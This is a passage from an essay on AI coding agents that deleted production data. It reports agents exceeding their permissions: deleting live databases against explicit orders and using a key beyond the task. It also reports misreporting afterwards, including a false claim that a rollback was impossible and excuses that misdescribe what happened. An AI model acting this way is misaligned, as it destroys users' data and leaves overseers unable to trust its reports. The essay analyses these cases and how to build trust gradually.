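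Railway has the request, so the admission doesn't depend on the agent's word. The excuse is plausible, because the agent was working in the test version at the time. But Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis, and the wording of that diagnosis gives some reason for doubt. In it, the agent quotes an instruction never to guess, then says that it guessed. It also confesses to breaking a rule against destructive git commands, which are commands to a program that tracks versions of code. The request to Railway was not a git command. The purpose of the rule obviously covers the deletion, but an agent inclined to agree with an angry user might have confessed to breaking it anyway.

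The excuse is false if the deletion was a slip or a pursued aim, so the statement can't settle which of the three it was. A tester could recreate the job with dummy data and, in half the runs, tell the agent clearly that the volume also holds live records. If the agent deletes the volume only in the runs without the warning, that would support the excuse. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports such a test.

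A court would not need such a test to decide whether PocketOS owes the rental companies money. But the result would interest people who hold only humans responsible, because if the agent stops when it sees a clear label, Railway looks more at fault for not having one.

The Replit case shows what can happen when someone believes an agent too easily. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. It deleted records of more than 1,200 executives, then said it had panicked when it saw empty query results and that nobody could restore the data. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin found the next day that Replit's ordinary rollback function worked. He told Fortune (2025) that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim.

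SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups, so the claim that many people called a lie may have been a mistake. The distinction would matter to a developer deciding how to retrain the agent, but it mattered less to Lemkin, who could have tested the claim by trying to recover the data.

Agents' excuses also tend to sound like the ones people give. The Replit agent blamed panic. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that apologised for a typo, although it had apparently mistaken the developer's main folder for a temporary copy. A typo would be a slip, but mistaking one folder for another is a mistaken belief, so the agent's own description is a poor basis for classifying what happened.

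### Whether it gets the next task

Fiqh has a procedure for deciding when to trust someone whose judgment is uncertain. The Qur'an (4:6) tells guardians to test orphans and hand over their property once they show sound judgment. In his Shafi'i manual, al-Nawawi explains how to test a merchant's son. The boy haggles over a purchase, but the guardian concludes the sale himself and must repeat the test at least once. A company could similarly let an agent propose deletions for a while and have a person carry them out. After its own experience, SaaStr recommends a similar approach, starting agents with few permissions and adding more as they prove reliable. The analogy covers only the procedure, since the boy is on his way to managing his own affairs.

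Someone who looks only at outcomes might let the PocketOS agent return to the same work fairly soon, because a user can now undo its worst mistake. Someone who holds only people responsible could agree, provided that a named person watched the agent. The third view requires more, because the decision also depends on what the agent would do in a different job. A tendency to copy identifiers wrongly would be dangerous wherever identifiers matter, while a mistaken belief about Railway's storage might cause no trouble elsewhere. An agent that had knowingly destroyed data to get past an obstacle might do something similar with payments or messages.

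Even the innocent explanations of the deletion don't account for the agent's use of the key. Whether or not it then chose the right volume, the agent had looked beyond its task for a way to do something it had no permission to do. That would be a reason to keep it away from other keys even if a test fully confirmed its excuse.

Lemkin said in July 2025 that he would never trust Replit again (Athrappully, 2025, *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*). By 2026 SaaStr was running its marketing and customer service on agents built with Replit, alongside three human staff. This doesn't necessarily mean he trusted the same system again, because Replit had by then separated test data from live data. Its system also now revises its agents' instructions every night, so often that Masad could not tell him exactly what had changed. A hunter can judge a dog by its record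 because it remains the same dog, but an agent's record, and any evidence about its aims, may describe a version that no longer exists.

Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane also remained "bullish" on AI after getting his data back. His optimism is easier to understand for coding than it would be for paying invoices. A hosting company can hold a deletion for 48 hours with little disruption, but a supplier expecting payment on Friday would notice a two-day delay, and money sent to the wrong person may be impossible to recover.
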